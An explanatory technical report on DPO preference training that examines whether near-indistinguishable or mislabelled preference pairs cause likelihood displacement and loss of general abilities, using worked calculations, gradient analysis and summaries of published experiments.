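# Near-indistinguishable preference pairs and capability loss in alignment training

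## How preference training works, and the claim about close pairs

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. Developers take a model that can already answer questions, show it two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and adjust the model to favour that response more strongly. The prompt and its two labelled responses form a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which most research on the subject now uses. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs, whereas older methods first train a separate model to score responses and then apply reinforcement learning.

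Oddly, DPO training often makes the preferred response less probable, along with the rejected one. Several groups trace this to pairs whose two responses are nearly alike, and others blame pairs with the wrong label. These explanations can lead to a larger claim that such pairs damage the model's general abilities, and that developers should remove them, relabel them or change the training objective. That claim combines several smaller ones, which are easier to separate after seeing how preference training works.

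### From tokens to preference pairs

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A response of 150 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −104 (in natural logarithms). Such low values are normal, because any particular long response is extremely unlikely, much like any particular shuffle of a deck of cards. Changes in the log-probability are more informative than its size.

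Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before preference training. They collect good responses and train the model to reproduce them by raising their log-probabilities. These responses can come from a separate collection or be the preferred responses from the preference pairs; *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes both practices. When SFT uses the preferred responses, a fall in their probability during DPO undoes part of what SFT taught.

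Pairs have a practical advantage over SFT data, which is that people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. But learning from choices requires some rule that connects a choice to the quality of the responses. DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score, its reward $r$, and makes the chance that response A beats response B depend only on the difference in reward:

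$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95 percent. Under this model, two responses of nearly equal quality should each be preferred about half the time. A typical preference dataset records only which response was preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among DPO's weaknesses that it gives slight and strong preferences equal weight in training.

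### The DPO loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Rafailov and colleagues derive theirs from an older goal, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The ideal model for that goal has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving this for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the ideal model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and with it goes any need for a separate reward model. What remains, for one pair, is this:

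$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The model being trained, with adjustable parameters θ, gives response $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ after prompt $x$, and the reference model gives it probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The positive number β sets how strongly the model is tied to the reference model. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the implicit margin, which is β times how much more training has raised the preferred response's log-probability than the rejected one's. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs.

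Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives an example with β = 0.1 in which the prompt asks for an explanation of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old. The log-probability of the preferred answer, about two magic coins, has risen from −16.1 to −15.3, while that of the rejected answer, a textbook definition, has fallen from −12.5 to −12.8. The implicit margin is therefore 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.11, and the loss is 0.64, a little below the 0.69 at which every pair starts. The loss has fallen even though the rejected answer is still about twelve times as likely as the preferred one, because it measures changes relative to the reference model, not which answer is more likely.

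### Why the preferred response can lose probability

Suppose β is again 0.1 and a pair starts with log-probabilities of −100 for the preferred response and −105 for the rejected one. We can compare three possible results of training using the same arithmetic.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Implicit margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −105 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both rise | −80 | −100 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
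| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −95 | −115 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Both fall | −120 | −140 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

All three outcomes widen the gap by 15 and give exactly the same loss. In the last, the preferred response becomes about $e^{20}$ times less likely than before, a factor of nearly 500 million, yet the loss still falls. *C2-DPO* (2025) attributes this to the loss placing only one constraint on two probabilities. The two probabilities can also shrink towards zero together without any penalty, whereas they can rise only until they add up to one.

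The reference model doesn't prevent this, though it is meant to keep the trained model from drifting too far. For any given pair it contributes two fixed numbers, and only the difference between them affects the loss, so nothing in the loss ties either response to its old probability. This is true for any β, but β does affect how far the probabilities can move. Roitman gives 0.1 as the usual starting value, while *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.01. At 0.01, the "both fall" outcome has an implicit margin of only 0.15 and a loss of 0.62, so most of the possible reduction in loss remains, and the two responses have to move ten times as far apart to reach the same loss as at 0.1.

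The pattern occurs in real training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on a single prompt that called for a one-word answer, with "Yes" preferred and "No" rejected. Across ten runs, each with a different prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 during training. The tokens that gained the most probability included other spellings of the same word, such as a lower-case "yes".

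Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, and this report uses their definition, in which training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The term also applies to a single pair if its preferred response is less probable after training than before. Roitman calls it "likelihood collapse", and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

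Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when probability moves from one good answer to another with the same meaning, and catastrophic when it moves to substantially less preferable responses. In their simplest example of the catastrophic kind, a model trained to prefer "No" over "Never" becomes much more likely to answer "Yes". You can't tell which kind it is from the size of the drop alone. A drop by a factor of $e^{20}$ over a response of 150 tokens takes the typical probability per token from about 0.51 to about 0.45. That could be a harmless change of phrasing or the start of a serious problem, and to tell, you have to look at what the model writes instead.

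### Win rates and tests of ability

A few datasets and benchmarks recur in nearly every study. UltraFeedback is a large collection of responses that GPT-4 rated for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and its "binarized" version turns those ratings into preference pairs. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for the length of its answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to an opening question and a follow-up on a ten-point scale. GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school math problems whose numerical answers a program can check.

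Of the three benchmarks, only GSM8K tests an ability in the ordinary sense. The other two use a judge model to rate the answers. The judge is often GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, though Gao and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model, in many of their experiments. Such judges respond to tone, layout and thoroughness as well as correctness, and a model could improve on the first three while getting worse at arithmetic.

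The distinction matters because models trained with DPO usually score well with judges. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO, leaving the close pairs in. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 24.06 to 32.59 percent, while its MT-Bench score barely moved, from 7.90 to 7.93. Neither result shows whether the model can still do the arithmetic it could do before training, and most studies of close pairs report only results of this type.

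In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measure forgetting and alignment separately. They average a model's scores on general benchmarks, covering areas such as knowledge, reasoning, code and mathematics, and define forgetting as the drop in this average from the reference model to the trained one. Researchers often call this drop the alignment tax. They measure alignment by preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher log-probability. Preference accuracy has the same limitation as the DPO loss, because it stays the same if both log-probabilities fall by an equal amount. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also tests abilities directly, with tasks such as extracting information and producing JSON, a structured data format.

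### The claim as four premises

Developers already act on the belief that close pairs are bad for training. In safety training, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) keeps a pair only if the safety scores of its two responses differ by more than a threshold because, it argues, marginal differences provide "weak or misleading learning signals" and can destabilize training. The teams behind two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, built a wide gap into their data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both took preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The argument for the larger claim has four premises.

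1. Close or mislabelled pairs make both probabilities fall. Razin and colleagues argue from theory that the more similar two responses are, the more the preferred one tends to lose. Chen and colleagues make the same connection for pairs to which the reference model gives nearly equal likelihoods; they call such pairs "noisy", but do not presume that the labels are wrong.

2. The lost probability goes to worse outputs. Probabilities over all possible responses sum to one, so if both members of a pair lose, something else gains. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) locates the gain among responses outside the training data. That they are also worse is an additional assumption.

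3. The model's general abilities suffer as a result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is cautious here and describes the exact impact of displacement as "not well known".

4. Removing the pairs, correcting their labels or changing the loss repairs the harm.

Each of these claims is tested separately below, because one can be true while another is false. Filtering might raise a win rate for reasons unrelated to displacement, for instance because the remaining pairs contain better writing. Filtering would then work even though the explanation for it was wrong. Abilities might also decline after DPO with or without close pairs in the data. The papers also don't all define "close" the same way. *Patching LLM Like Software* applies its threshold to scores for the text, while Chen and colleagues apply theirs to the reference model's probabilities, and a pair can easily fall under one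 threshold and not the other.

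## Four ways two responses can be close, and how a wrong label differs

Papers on preference training describe pairs as similar, ambiguous, noisy or difficult, often as if these words meant the same thing. The words cover at least four properties. The two texts can overlap, the model can represent them alike internally, a judge can rate them about equally, or the pair can be hard for the model to learn. The same discussions also mention wrong labels, which are annotation mistakes and can occur however different the two responses are. A few invented pairs show that a pair can have one of these properties without the others.

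| Pair | Text | Quality gap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proofs that differ in one digit, which makes one of them false | Nearly identical | Large | Correct |
| Two refusals of a dangerous request, in different words | Different | Small | Nearly arbitrary |
| Two equally good essays | Different | None | Arbitrary |
| A right answer and a wrong one, with the wrong one marked as preferred | Different | Large | Wrong |

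The table has no columns for internal representation or difficulty because both depend on the model, and you can't read them off the page.

### Text and internal representation

Text overlap is the easiest property to measure. The edit distance between two responses is the smallest number of tokens you must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. People often divide this by the length of the longer response to get a normalized distance, which ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1. The two proofs have an edit distance of 1, so if each is 300 tokens long, their normalized distance is about 0.003.

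Pairs like that are unusual in chat data. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-2-7B-Chat and paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The two were 427 token edits apart on average. When one answer came from Gemma-2-9B and the other from Mistral-7B, the average was 542. The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model, here Llama-2-7B-Chat, rose much more, from 32 to 226. Near-equal likelihood, which is what Chen and colleagues mean by a "noisy" pair, is therefore different from shared text, and it doesn't guarantee the other kinds of closeness either.

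Huang and Goyal want the two responses to be close in text and likelihood, as long as one is clearly better. They score a pair by dividing a measure of the reward gap by the sum of the distances in text and likelihood, reasoning that a model learns best when most of the differences it sees are relevant. By that standard the two proofs make an excellent pair, although they are an extreme case of the overlap that other researchers blame for falling probabilities.

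Two responses can also be close in the model's internal representation. As a language model processes a response, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. A simple way to compare two responses is to multiply the matching entries of their final lists and add up the results. A large total means that the lists contain large numbers or, treated as vectors, point in similar directions. The CHES score is a more elaborate comparison that uses the lists at every token.

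Two responses can be alike in this sense without sharing much text. To build a dataset for teaching models to refuse unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from the model itself. The models already refused fairly often, so for over 70 percent of the prompts both answers were refusals. Pairs of refusals tended to rank as more alike on a length-adjusted CHES score than pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. A count of token edits doesn't measure this similarity, which comes from both answers refusing the request.

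### The quality gap

The quality gap is the difference between two scores, so it depends on the scorer. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) subtract the ratings that come with the dataset, which go up to 10. Other researchers score both responses with a reward model and subtract, and they often call the result the external or explicit margin.

Some pairs in UltraFeedback have tied ratings. In one that Pang and colleagues reproduce, the prompt asks for a creative replacement for a word in a sentence about brainstorming. Both responses choose "infuse" and differ only in a preposition, and both are rated 8. In another, a user asks how the assistant has been. One response explains that an AI has no feelings and the other replies that it is doing well, and both are rated 7. Those two answers share little text, and many people would firmly prefer one of them.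 An equal rating may only mean that the judge's scale is too coarse to capture the difference between the responses. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, add that even annotators who agree on which response is better may give inconsistent scores.

Some developers skip the scoring and assume that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker model's. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the difference in capability between the two models the generator-level delta, and the difference within one pair the sample-level delta. They paired solutions to math problems from larger models with solutions from a small one, s1-3B, and had a judge model rate the reasoning on a five-point scale. On how well each step followed from the last, s1-7B's solutions scored an average of 0.96 points higher than s1-3B's,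 and s1-32B's scored 2 points higher.

A model that is better on average can still give the worse answer in many pairs. In Huang and Goyal's data, Gemma-2-9B is the stronger model, but the reward model scored Mistral-7B's answer higher in roughly 30 percent of pairs. Labeling every Gemma answer as preferred therefore contradicts the reward model in about 30 percent of pairs and halves the average reward gap, even though the responses are the same. The data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 also rely on the stronger model giving the better answer, but their two source models differ so much in size that there should be far fewer reversals.

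### Difficulty for the model

Gao and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by how late in training a model learns it. They train the model with DPO on some pairs and track its implicit margin on held-out pairs. A pair's learned step is the earliest training step after which this margin stays above 0.4. With their β of 0.01, this means that the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's must be more than 40 higher than under the reference model. For 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, learned steps ranged from 1 to 948. The order in which models learned the pairs was similar across four models and ten different samples of training data, so chance in a single training run does not fully explain a pair's difficulty.

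Computing the learned step takes a lot of compute because the model must be tested after every update, so Gao and colleagues use validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half, and compute the DPO loss of each pair under the model that didn't train on it. They do this for three random splits and average the results. The ranking by validation loss closely matched the ranking by learned step, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

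A pair can be difficult for a model even when one response is clearly better. One example asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The preferred response is right and the rejected one is far off. But for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, this pair was harder than about 60 percent of the dataset, presumably because the model couldn't do the sum. In the easiest pairs, one answer is short and plain and the other is full of giggles and bouncing.

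A validation loss of 0.69 corresponds to an implicit margin of zero. A higher loss means that training on the other half of the data moved the model towards the rejected response. This could be because the pair requires a skill the model lacks or because its label is wrong, and the loss doesn't show which. One of the hardest pairs that Gao and colleagues print is a request to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response only punctuates the line, while the preferred one also rambles about the scenery. They consider such labels likely mistakes. However, reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs didn't remove the harm from training on them, which suggests that most of those labels were not wrong, though a sizeable minority could have been.

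*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead calls a pair difficult when its implicit margin is small. It argues that the model learns more from such pairs because the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows. That argument assumes margins of zero or more. If the model strongly favours the rejected response, the margin is far below zero and the gradient is even larger.

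### What a wrong label changes

Swapping the labels on a pair reverses the direction of the quality gap but leaves its size, the texts and the internal representations unchanged. It also changes the pair's difficulty, measured by validation loss, by an amount that depends on the model's implicit margin. If the margin on a held-out pair is 2, the loss is 0.13 with the original label and 2.13 with the reversed one, so an easy pair with the wrong label looks like a very hard pair.

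Small gaps and wrong labels are still related, and the Bradley-Terry model says how closely. If one response leads the other by a reward gap of $d$, the chance that a label favours the worse response is

$$P(\text{contrary label}) = \sigma(-d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

A gap of 0.2 gives about 45 percent contrary labels, and a gap of 2 gives about 12 percent. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 2. About 28 percent of all labels are then contrary, and nearly four fifths of those are on the close pairs. Removing the close half cuts the rate to about 12 percent. Filtering out small gaps therefore also removes many contrary labels, so if a model improves after filtering, the improvement alone doesn't show whether the small gaps or the contrary labels were harming it.

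The gaps in this arithmetic are differences in Bradley-Terry reward, which have no fixed conversion to rating points. A label that favors the weaker response is also not always an error. If 45 people in 100 prefer the slightly weaker essay, they may just have different tastes, and if two responses are exactly tied, neither label is wrong.

UltraFeedback's labels come from ratings, not votes, so wrong labels come from errors in the ratings. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) models this as a random error added to the reward gap. An error of a given size is more likely to reverse a narrow gap than a wide one, so small gaps are still linked to wrong labels.

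Random error doesn't account for every wrong label, because a scorer can also favour the wrong response by a large margin. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example in which a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one. The language model's implicit margin was −5.5, in favour of the correct answer. A filter that removes pairs with small score gaps would keep this pair and might rank it among the best.

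### How common small gaps are

Many pairs in the standard datasets have small rating gaps. Pang and colleagues plotted the gaps in UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, and in a 7,000-pair collection from the company Argilla. They report that about half the pairs in each have a gap below one point. Their counts for UltraFeedback differ a little, with 18,653 pairs below 1 and 30,653 below 1.5. Many of the ratings they print fall on half points, so probably about half the pairs have a gap of one point or less.

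Deng and colleagues computed margins for UltraFeedback, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Both the external margins, from a reward model, and the implicit ones also cluster around zero. The clustering of the implicit margins may be partly an effect of the method, because the model that produced them had trained on only 2,000 pairs, which gave it little chance to change any response's probability much.

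### Whether the measures pick out the same pairs

External and implicit margins mostly flag different pairs as close, so the choice between them matters. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two on UltraFeedback, and the reward model scored some pairs with high implicit margins strongly the other way. Chittepu and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's rating gaps with the implicit margins of models trained with variants of DPO. The variant that ranked the most unseen pairs correctly was not the one whose margins best tracked the size of the rating gaps, so a model can rank responses well but estimate the gap between them less well.

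Deng and colleagues found that the implicit margins of a 1-billion-parameter model correlate strongly with those of a 3-billion-parameter model. Reward models agreed less in one of their tests, where pairs with a large margin under one model often had a small margin under another of similar benchmark quality. The weak correlation between external and implicit margins is therefore hard to attribute to noise in the implicit margins, and it is more likely that the two measure different things.

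The evidence on validation loss is mixed. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups and found that response lengths, reward gaps and GPT-4 rating gaps overlapped heavily across the groups. Pang and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between rating gap and validation loss. Taken literally, this means that pairs with wide gaps are harder, but Pang and colleagues conclude the opposite, so the result is hard to interpret. They also found that pairs with wider rating gaps tended to be closer together according to a separate embedding model, which they suspect is at fault.

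Researchers also disagree about which pairs to keep. According to Huang and colleagues, some studies get better models by selecting pairs with large explicit margins, and others by selecting pairs with small implicit margins. A pair with two small margins would therefore be kept under the second rule but rejected under the first. Huang and colleagues score each pair by subtracting the size of its implicit margin from the size of its explicit margin, so the pairs that score highest are those that a reward model separates clearly and the language model does not yet separate.

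Because the measures agree so little, a result about "close" pairs applies only to the property that the experiment varied. The main experiments varied different properties, as follows.

| Study | What it varies |
|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Similarity of internal representations, with edit distance as a comparison |
| Chen and colleagues | Gap between the two likelihoods under the reference model |
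| Pang and colleagues | Rating gap |
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss |
| Deng and colleagues | External and implicit margins combined |
| Huang and colleagues | Explicit margin minus implicit margin |
| Lee and colleagues | Judged quality of reasoning and, separately, which answers are correct |

Most of these experiments sort or filter existing pairs instead of rewriting them, so other properties can change along with the one in the table. Lee and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the label. They use the same 3,500 problems to build pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers, including pairs that mark the incorrect answer as preferred.

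## Why shared text can make both responses less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses widens, even if both log-probabilities fall. Both depend on the same model parameters, so a training step that makes one response less likely usually changes the probability of the other. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan et al., 2024) calls this gradient entanglement and derives the conditions under which it makes the preferred response less likely.

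### One training step

A gradient lists, for every parameter in the model, how fast some quantity changes as that parameter increases. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $g^-$ the gradient of the rejected response's. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -c\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the implicit margin. The weight $c$ equals β/2 at the start of training and shrinks as the margin grows. Training moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, so with learning rate η it adds $\eta c\,(g^+ - g^-)$ to them. This step follows the preferred response's gradient and goes against the rejected one's.

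For a small step, the change in a log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient and the step, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product of a gradient with itself is its squared norm, a measure of its size. Writing $s$ for the step constant $\eta c$, we get

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx s\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right)$$

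$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx s\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)$$

The squared norm in each line is the effect of training on that response, and the inner product is the side effect of training on the other. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the inner product is positive. Lowering the probability of the rejected response then also lowers the probability of the preferred one, and raising the probability of the preferred response also raises that of the rejected one.

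Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the rejected one, the inner product is 5, and $s$ is 0.01. The preferred log-probability changes by 0.01 × (4 − 5) = −0.01 and the rejected one by 0.01 × (5 − 9) = −0.04. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between them grows by 0.03, so the loss falls. With other values, both responses can become more likely, or the preferred one can become more likely while the rejected one becomes less likely.

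| | Squared norm, preferred | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change, preferred | Change, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They move apart | 4 | 9 | 2 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Both fall | 4 | 9 | 5 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Both rise | 9 | 4 | 5 | +0.04 | +0.01 |

The preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, when the inner product of their gradients is smaller than both squared norms. Both become less likely when the inner product exceeds only the preferred response's squared norm, and both become more likely when it exceeds only the rejected response's. It can't exceed both, so the preferred response can't become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely. The gap between them always changes by $s\lVert g^+ - g^-\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so it can't narrow.

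The "both rise" row is the "both fall" pair with its labels swapped. When similar gradients make the two probabilities move together, the larger gradient determines whether they rise or fall. If both squared norms were 9 and the inner product 8.9, the preferred response would rise by 0.001 and the rejected one would fall by 0.001, which are the right directions but very small changes. So similarity alone doesn't predict that the preferred response will lose probability, because the rejected response must also have the larger gradient.

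When the preferred and rejected responses are identical, their gradients cancel and the pair has no effect on DPO training. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which both responses are "Female."

### How often gradients overlap

Yang and colleagues also measured the gradients for UltraFeedback's test pairs, using Llama-3-8B after SFT but before preference training. The inner product of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients was positive for 71.4 percent of pairs, and smaller than the squared norm of the rejected response's gradient for 81.7 percent.

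These figures and the formulas above give a rough limit on how common the harmful case is. For about 18 percent of pairs, a DPO step on that pair alone would raise the probability of both responses. The preferred response can become less likely only if the inner product is positive but smaller than the rejected response's squared norm, which is true of at most 53 percent of pairs. For the other 47 percent or more, the pair's own training step doesn't lower the probability of its preferred response. Yet after DPO training, the preferred responses had lost probability on average across the test set. The falls may have been larger than the rises, the gradients may have changed during training, or steps on other pairs may have made these responses less likely too. The single-pair formulas include the size of each change, but not changes in the gradients during training or the effects of other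 pairs.

DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, but other losses don't have to. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same analysis applies to any loss that depends only on the two log-probabilities. Such losses use the same two gradients and differ only in how they weight them. For the pair in the "both fall" row, the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the preferred gradient has between 1.25 and 1.8 times the weight of the rejected one. DPO's ratio of 1 is below this range, so both fall. At a ratio of 2, both would rise.

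The range narrows as the gradients become more alike. In this example the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two norms, is 5/6. As it approaches 1, both limits of the range approach 1.5, the ratio of the two norms. The ratio must therefore be set precisely when the gradients are nearly identical, and no fixed ratio suits every pair because the norms differ. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that cosine similarities were typically positive but below 1 in models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, so the range did exist in practice.

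### Where in the response the probability falls

Pal and colleagues had linked falling probabilities to pairs with a small edit distance earlier in 2024. Yuan and colleagues analyse the simplest such case, in which two responses of equal length differ in a single token before the end. They estimate that, in the preferred response, one DPO step leaves the probability of the tokens before the difference unchanged, raises that of the differing token, and lowers that of the shared tokens after it.

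Suppose the preferred response is "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level" and the rejected one has 50 instead of 100. Before the number, both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so their gradients cancel. At the number, the context is still the same, and training makes "100" more likely and "50" less likely. After the number, the tokens are the same but the contexts differ. Training makes "sea level" more likely after "100" and less likely after "50", and the contexts are so similar that the model uses largely the same parameters for both.

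These two effects would cancel if they were equally strong. But the gradient is larger for a token with a lower probability, and a model trained on some physics will assign "sea level" a lower probability after the wrong number. Suppose it gives the next token of the ending a probability of 0.9 after "100" and 0.7 after "50", with a single alternative taking the rest, and that any adjustment to the token scores applies equally in both contexts. The squared gradient norms are then 0.02 and 0.18, and the inner product of the gradients is 0.06. The token's log-probability changes by −0.04$s$ in the preferred response and by −0.12$s$ in the rejected one, so both fall and the gap widens, as in the earlier example.

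The number gains far more than any one of these tokens loses. If the model gives "100" a probability of 0.5 and "50" a probability of 0.3, the log-probability of "100" rises by 0.8$s$. Twenty shared tokens that each lose 0.04$s$ cancel that gain. With fifty of them, the log-probability of the whole preferred response falls by 1.2$s$. A longer shared ending makes the total fall larger, even though the model has learned the right number.

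This account relies on an estimate for a single small step in a simplified model, where training on one position does not affect the others. In a real language model, all positions share parameters, and Yuan and colleagues explain in an appendix that a long shared beginning can also raise the inner product above the preferred response's squared norm.

The calculation also assumes that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the preferred token than after the rejected one. If we swap the two probabilities, so that the model gives the shared token 0.7 after "100" and 0.9 after "50", the ending becomes more likely in both responses. SFT on the preferred responses makes the original assumption plausible, because it has already trained the model to produce each ending in its preferred context. The assumption is less safe when the preferred response corrects a mistake that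 the model tends to make, because the model may then give the ending a higher probability after the mistake than after the correction.

### Tests on GPT-2 and larger models

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of a shared ending by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to label the sentiment of a text. In one version, each answer was a single token, so the preferred and rejected answers shared no text. The other two versions added the same ending to both answers, short in one version and long in the other. Training on single-token answers made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. When the answers shared an ending, the preferred answer lost probability overall.

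In a token-by-token comparison, the gradients for the shared ending were also much more alike than those for the sentiment words. This supports the explanation that the shared ending makes the two answers' probabilities move together.

The experiment supports the condition on the inner product less clearly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that for the answers with short and long endings, the inner product did not exceed the preferred answer's squared norm. According to the formulas, the preferred answer's probability should then have kept rising, but it fell when the answers shared an ending. Steps on other pairs could explain the difference, as could the error in treating each step as infinitely small. The condition is a better guide to which way overlap pushes the probabilities than to exactly when the preferred one starts to fall.

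Results from larger models show that shared text alone doesn't determine whether both responses become more or less likely. Yuan and colleagues applied DPO to two models using TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries both rose for Mistral 7B and both fell for Llama-3 8B. The summaries overlapped to the same degree in both runs, so the difference must come from the models or the way they were prepared. In a run by Chen, Wu and colleagues on different data, however, DPO lowered both probabilities for a Mistral model of the same size.

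The direction can also change during training. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tracked held-out pairs from four datasets while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO behaved like a loss designed to raise the preferred response's probability in the first steps, then like one designed to lower both probabilities for the rest of training. One possible reason is that a response's gradient tends to grow as the response becomes less likely. As training lowers the rejected response's probability, its gradient may become larger than the preferred response's, causing both probabilities to fall instead of rise.

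DPO showed this pattern on all four datasets, even though they differ widely in how much text the two responses share. A large overlap may strengthen the effect, but it evidently isn't necessary.

### Pairs that differ only where it matters

Several groups have deliberately built preference pairs in which one response is a light edit of the other, which suggests that they don't consider shared text harmful in itself. They reason, much as Huang and Goyal do, that fewer irrelevant differences make the relevant one easier to learn.

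In their method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), D'Oosterlinck and colleagues take an answer from the model they want to train and ask GPT-4 Turbo to improve it with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. In one example, the model counts two Parisian restaurants in a table that lists three. The revision corrects the count but keeps most of the outline.

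Three other datasets used the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of the model's own answers. The second used answers from other models, which UltraFeedback had already ranked. The third paired the model's answer with a new one from GPT-4 Turbo, which was always labelled as preferred. The third dataset is a control because its preferred responses come from the same strong model as CLAIR's but are not revisions.

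The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, drawn from benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. It measures ability more directly than a win rate does. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints from each training run. Word overlap is the share of all distinct tokens in a pair that appear in both responses. APO-zero is a loss that separately rewards a higher probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response, instead of rewarding only the gap between them.

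| Preferred response | Word overlap | DPO, June questions | DPO, August questions | APO-zero, June questions | APO-zero, August questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision (CLAIR) | 43% | −1.68 | +2.77 | +2.93 | +4.39 |
| Better of the model's own two answers | 39% | +0.56 | +2.71 | +0.02 | +2.19 |
| Better answer from other models | 18% | −0.74 | +2.85 | −1.99 | +1.26 |
| Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24% | −6.94 | −4.40 | −2.72 | −12.02 |

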